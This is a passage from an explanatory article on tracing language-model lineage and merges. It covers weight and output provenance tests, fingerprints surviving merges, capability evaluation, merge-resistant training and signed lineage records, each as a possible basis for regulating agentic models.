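2. Check how well the order of the partners agrees with the original order. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, the order is random.
3. Combine the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong between unrelated models.

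With ten units, random pairing would reproduce the original order about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so the test can be extremely sensitive. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs from 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its descendants, including one trained on another 750 billion tokens, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. Similar training alone didn't produce a false match. Two models trained on the same data from different random starts gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, as expected for unrelated models.

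A second version of the test compares models of different shapes, but it does not give exact p-values. The researchers used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

The test is hard to use for detecting merges because the donor and recipient usually share a base, so they would test as related even before a merge. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish two models with a common ancestor from a model and its direct descendant. Their main experiments include a model built partly from another model's layers, but no weighted averages of models. The test is therefore best suited to identifying the base. An inspector can then subtract the base's weights from the finished model's and look for donors in the difference.

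### Tests that need only outputs

Often an inspector can send prompts to a model but can't see its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They give the tested model and its suspected parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so they also compare the tested model with a set of control models. They conclude that the suspected parent is the real one only if it agrees with the tested model significantly more often than every control does.

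Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 7,000 tries, which is still strong evidence after correcting for comparisons with ten controls.

On more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models. Asking more questions found more parents but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, just 55% of the identified parents were correct on the benchmark of larger, general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct on a more varied benchmark of small ones.

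Outputs are weaker evidence than weights. By one measure that Zhu and colleagues tried, two unrelated models had outputs closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did, even though Code Llama was built from Llama 2. A merge also has several parents, and the test of Nikolić and colleagues returns at most one. A model that is 70% Qwen-VL and 30% Search-R1 probably behaves more like Qwen-VL, so the test would probably miss Search-R1, the agent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that suits merges better. It repeatedly looks for a model that is unusually similar to the target and sets it aside, until none stands out. The models set aside are meant to include every true relative, with a chosen level of confidence. For a merged model, though, they might also include the base and several of its other descendants.

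All these lineage tests are more reliable for ordinary models than for ones that someone has deliberately altered to hide their origins.

### Fingerprints planted in advance

A donor model's developer can make detection easier by training the model to give a fixed, odd reply to a few secret prompts. This is called a fingerprint. If a merged model gives the same reply to those prompts, it almost certainly contains the donor.

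In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether such marks survive merging. They marked LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and merged it with WizardMath-7B, which has the same base. They also tested a watermark that identifies the model in its output when it runs at full numerical precision, but not when it runs in a compressed format. The two models' merging coefficients always added up to 1.

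| Marked model's share | Watermark found, task arithmetic | Watermark found, TIES | Fingerprints found, task arithmetic | Fingerprints found, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 7% | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.8 | 43.5% | 17.5% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Cong and colleagues conclude that fingerprints survive merging and watermarks don't. Their conclusion about fingerprints counts only merges that kept most of both models' skills. That is reasonable for a company worried about theft, because a merge that lost the stolen skill has little value. In the task arithmetic merge where the chat model had a 0.3 share, its fingerprint disappeared and the merged model refused 22% of harmful requests, the same as WizardMath alone. But Search-R1 also had a share of only 0.3 in its merge with Qwen-VL,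 and the merged model still searched more often. An agent could therefore pass on some of its behaviour without its fingerprint.

Whether a fingerprint survives merging also depends on its type. *DNF* (2026) reports that fingerprints triggered by ordinary-looking prompts largely vanished at intermediate merge coefficients, while those triggered by rare tokens mostly survived. *MergePrint* (2024) proposes fingerprints designed to withstand merging. An inspector can use these methods only if the donor's maker planted a fingerprint and shares the secret prompts.

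### Ancestry and ability

A model proven to contain an agent's task vector may still be a poor agent. When Li and colleagues merged a tool-use agent with a shopping agent, the ordinary merges were worse at multi-turn tool use than the original Qwen model. A least-squares fit could still find the tool agent's contribution in them, so a rule based on ancestry would restrict these merges and permit the original model, even though it is better at using tools.

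The inspector can just as easily make the opposite mistake and suspect too many models. A model with no specialist agent among its ancestors can still use tools well, because general chat training often teaches tool calling. If the inspector counts every ancestor that can call a tool, they will suspect nearly every descendant of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 chat models.

### Testing the finished model

The alternative is to ignore the model's ancestry and test it on the kind of work the rule is meant to cover. It then doesn't matter whether the skill came from a merge, distillation or direct training.

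McClendon's AppWorld experiment is a fair model for such a test. Each task ran in its own copy of the simulated apps, and fixed settings removed most of the randomness. The RAM+ merge completed more than twice as many of the 168 tasks as the original Qwen3-8B, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of tasks affects the size of the difference. No model completed more than one of the 63 hardest tasks, and excluding them widens the gap between the two completion rates from 9 to 15 percentage points.

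But a legal threshold requires more precision than a comparison with the original model does. If the threshold were 20% of these tasks, a score near it would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way from sampling alone. Halving that margin would require four times as many tasks.

The harder problem is eliciting the model's full ability, since a low score may only mean that the evaluator used the model badly. The same SLERP merge did better than its agent parent in one scaffold and much worse in another. Unmerged Qwen-VL got about twice as many MMSearch questions right when a fixed routine did the searching. Allowing repeated attempts can also raise the success rate. If a model finishes a job 15% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts 73% of the time. A user who can recognise a good result may care more about the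 73%.

A careful evaluator would try several scaffolds, both parents' chat templates, more than one attempt, and perhaps a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the most powerful of these and the hardest to set a limit on. One hundred examples were enough to restore the theorem prover's tool calling, so it would be odd to call the prover incapable of it. But fine-tuning also nearly tripled Qwen3-8B's score on Tau2, which looks more like teaching a new skill. If evaluators may fine-tune that much, almost any good general model will count as an agent. A rule based on testing would have to specify how much help the evaluator may give the model, and the sensible limit is probably what an ordinary user could do cheaply.

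### Releases that resist merging

Publishers could also try to stop others from merging their models at all. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, propose a training method called TRAP². It relies on the fact that merging usually rescales each donor's update, as averaging does. TRAP² therefore trains an update ΔW to work at full size and fail at other sizes, by minimising

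J = loss(W₀ + ΔW) − λ × average of w(s) × loss(W₀ + sΔW)

Here W₀ is the base, s is a random scale kept away from 1, and w(s) is normally 1/s to make up for the weaker training signal at small scales. The minus sign makes training reward a high loss at the wrong scales, and λ (not a merge coefficient here) sets the strength of that reward.

In tests on eight image tasks with the smaller CLIP model, protected and unprotected LoRA adapters both averaged 88.1% when used alone. The effect on merging is clearer with the larger CLIP, where ordinary merging worked better. The researchers merged eight adapters in 13 ways, tuning the coefficient each time. The best merge scored 74.6% with no protected adapters, but 59.5% when one of the eight was protected, slightly below the original model's 60.6% without adapters.

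The only test on a language model used Llama 3.1 8B with adapters for two sets of mathematics problems. The protected adapters worked normally alone, but accuracy collapsed when they were averaged with another adapter. Jang and colleagues say the method still needs testing on larger language models, and they didn't try it on agents.

Each training step took 1.72 times as long, although protected adapters often needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. Publishers also have to tune λ for every dataset. Other methods, such as PaRaMS and Merge-Lock, change a model after training by rewriting its weights in an equivalent form that no longer merges well with related models. Jang and colleagues found that PaRaMS hardly affected merging and that Merge-Lock ruined the adapters even when used alone, but this comparison is unfair to both methods because they were designed for complete models. *Defending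 Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) combines the two approaches, spreading important weights across layers during fine-tuning and then offsetting some of them. *Model Unmerging* (2025) proposes another method that works directly on the weights.

The larger drawback of protecting models against merging is that it hinders people with good reasons to merge. A community that trains a Basque model once and adds it to each new chat model couldn't do so if the chat models were protected. And a publisher who wants others to reuse an agent has no reason to protect it.

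### Recipes and signed records

Checking a declared merge recipe takes much less work than detecting an undeclared merge, and some developers already publish their recipes. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a 27-billion-parameter Arabic model, gives its merge as a formula, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three of the developers' own checkpoints. An inspector with those checkpoints could verify the formula in minutes.

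*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes the MergeKit configuration files for its 70-billion-parameter merges, which give the method, each donor's coefficient, and the share of each donor's changes to keep. An inspector couldn't reproduce the merges exactly from those files, because they identify one donor only as "SFT-v1" and omit the random seed, which matters because the method is a version of DARE and drops changes at random. Someone with both donors' weights could still use least squares to check the coefficients approximately, since the random errors nearly cancel over billions of weights.

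A signed lineage record would make such declarations harder to alter. Each publisher would list the hashes of the new model's files and of every parent's files, describe how the parents were combined, and cryptographically sign the record. Anyone could then trace a model's history from record to record, and changing an old entry would invalidate its signature. But a signature proves only who made the statement, so a publisher could still leave out a donor. As with training records, the history also stops at the first parent without a signed record.

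| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared recipes | Honest merges, and false recipes that an inspector can recompute | Merges nobody declares | Inspectors need every donor's weights |
| Signed lineage records | Altered declarations and gaps in a model's history | Donors left out from the start | Most publishers have to take part |
| Evaluation of final weights | Agentic skill from any source | Skill the evaluator fails to elicit | Long tests, repeated for every new merge |
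| Merge-resistant releases | Merges that use a protected donor, by making them fail | Donors already public or never protected | Extra training, and the loss of useful merges |

Evaluation has to be the main remedy for a rule about what a model can do, because it is the only one of the four that measures ability. Recipes and records would help evaluators choose the right tests. For instance, an evaluator who didn't know that a model contained Search-R1 might test it without a search engine or the text tags that Search-R1 learned to use, and wrongly conclude that it couldn't search.
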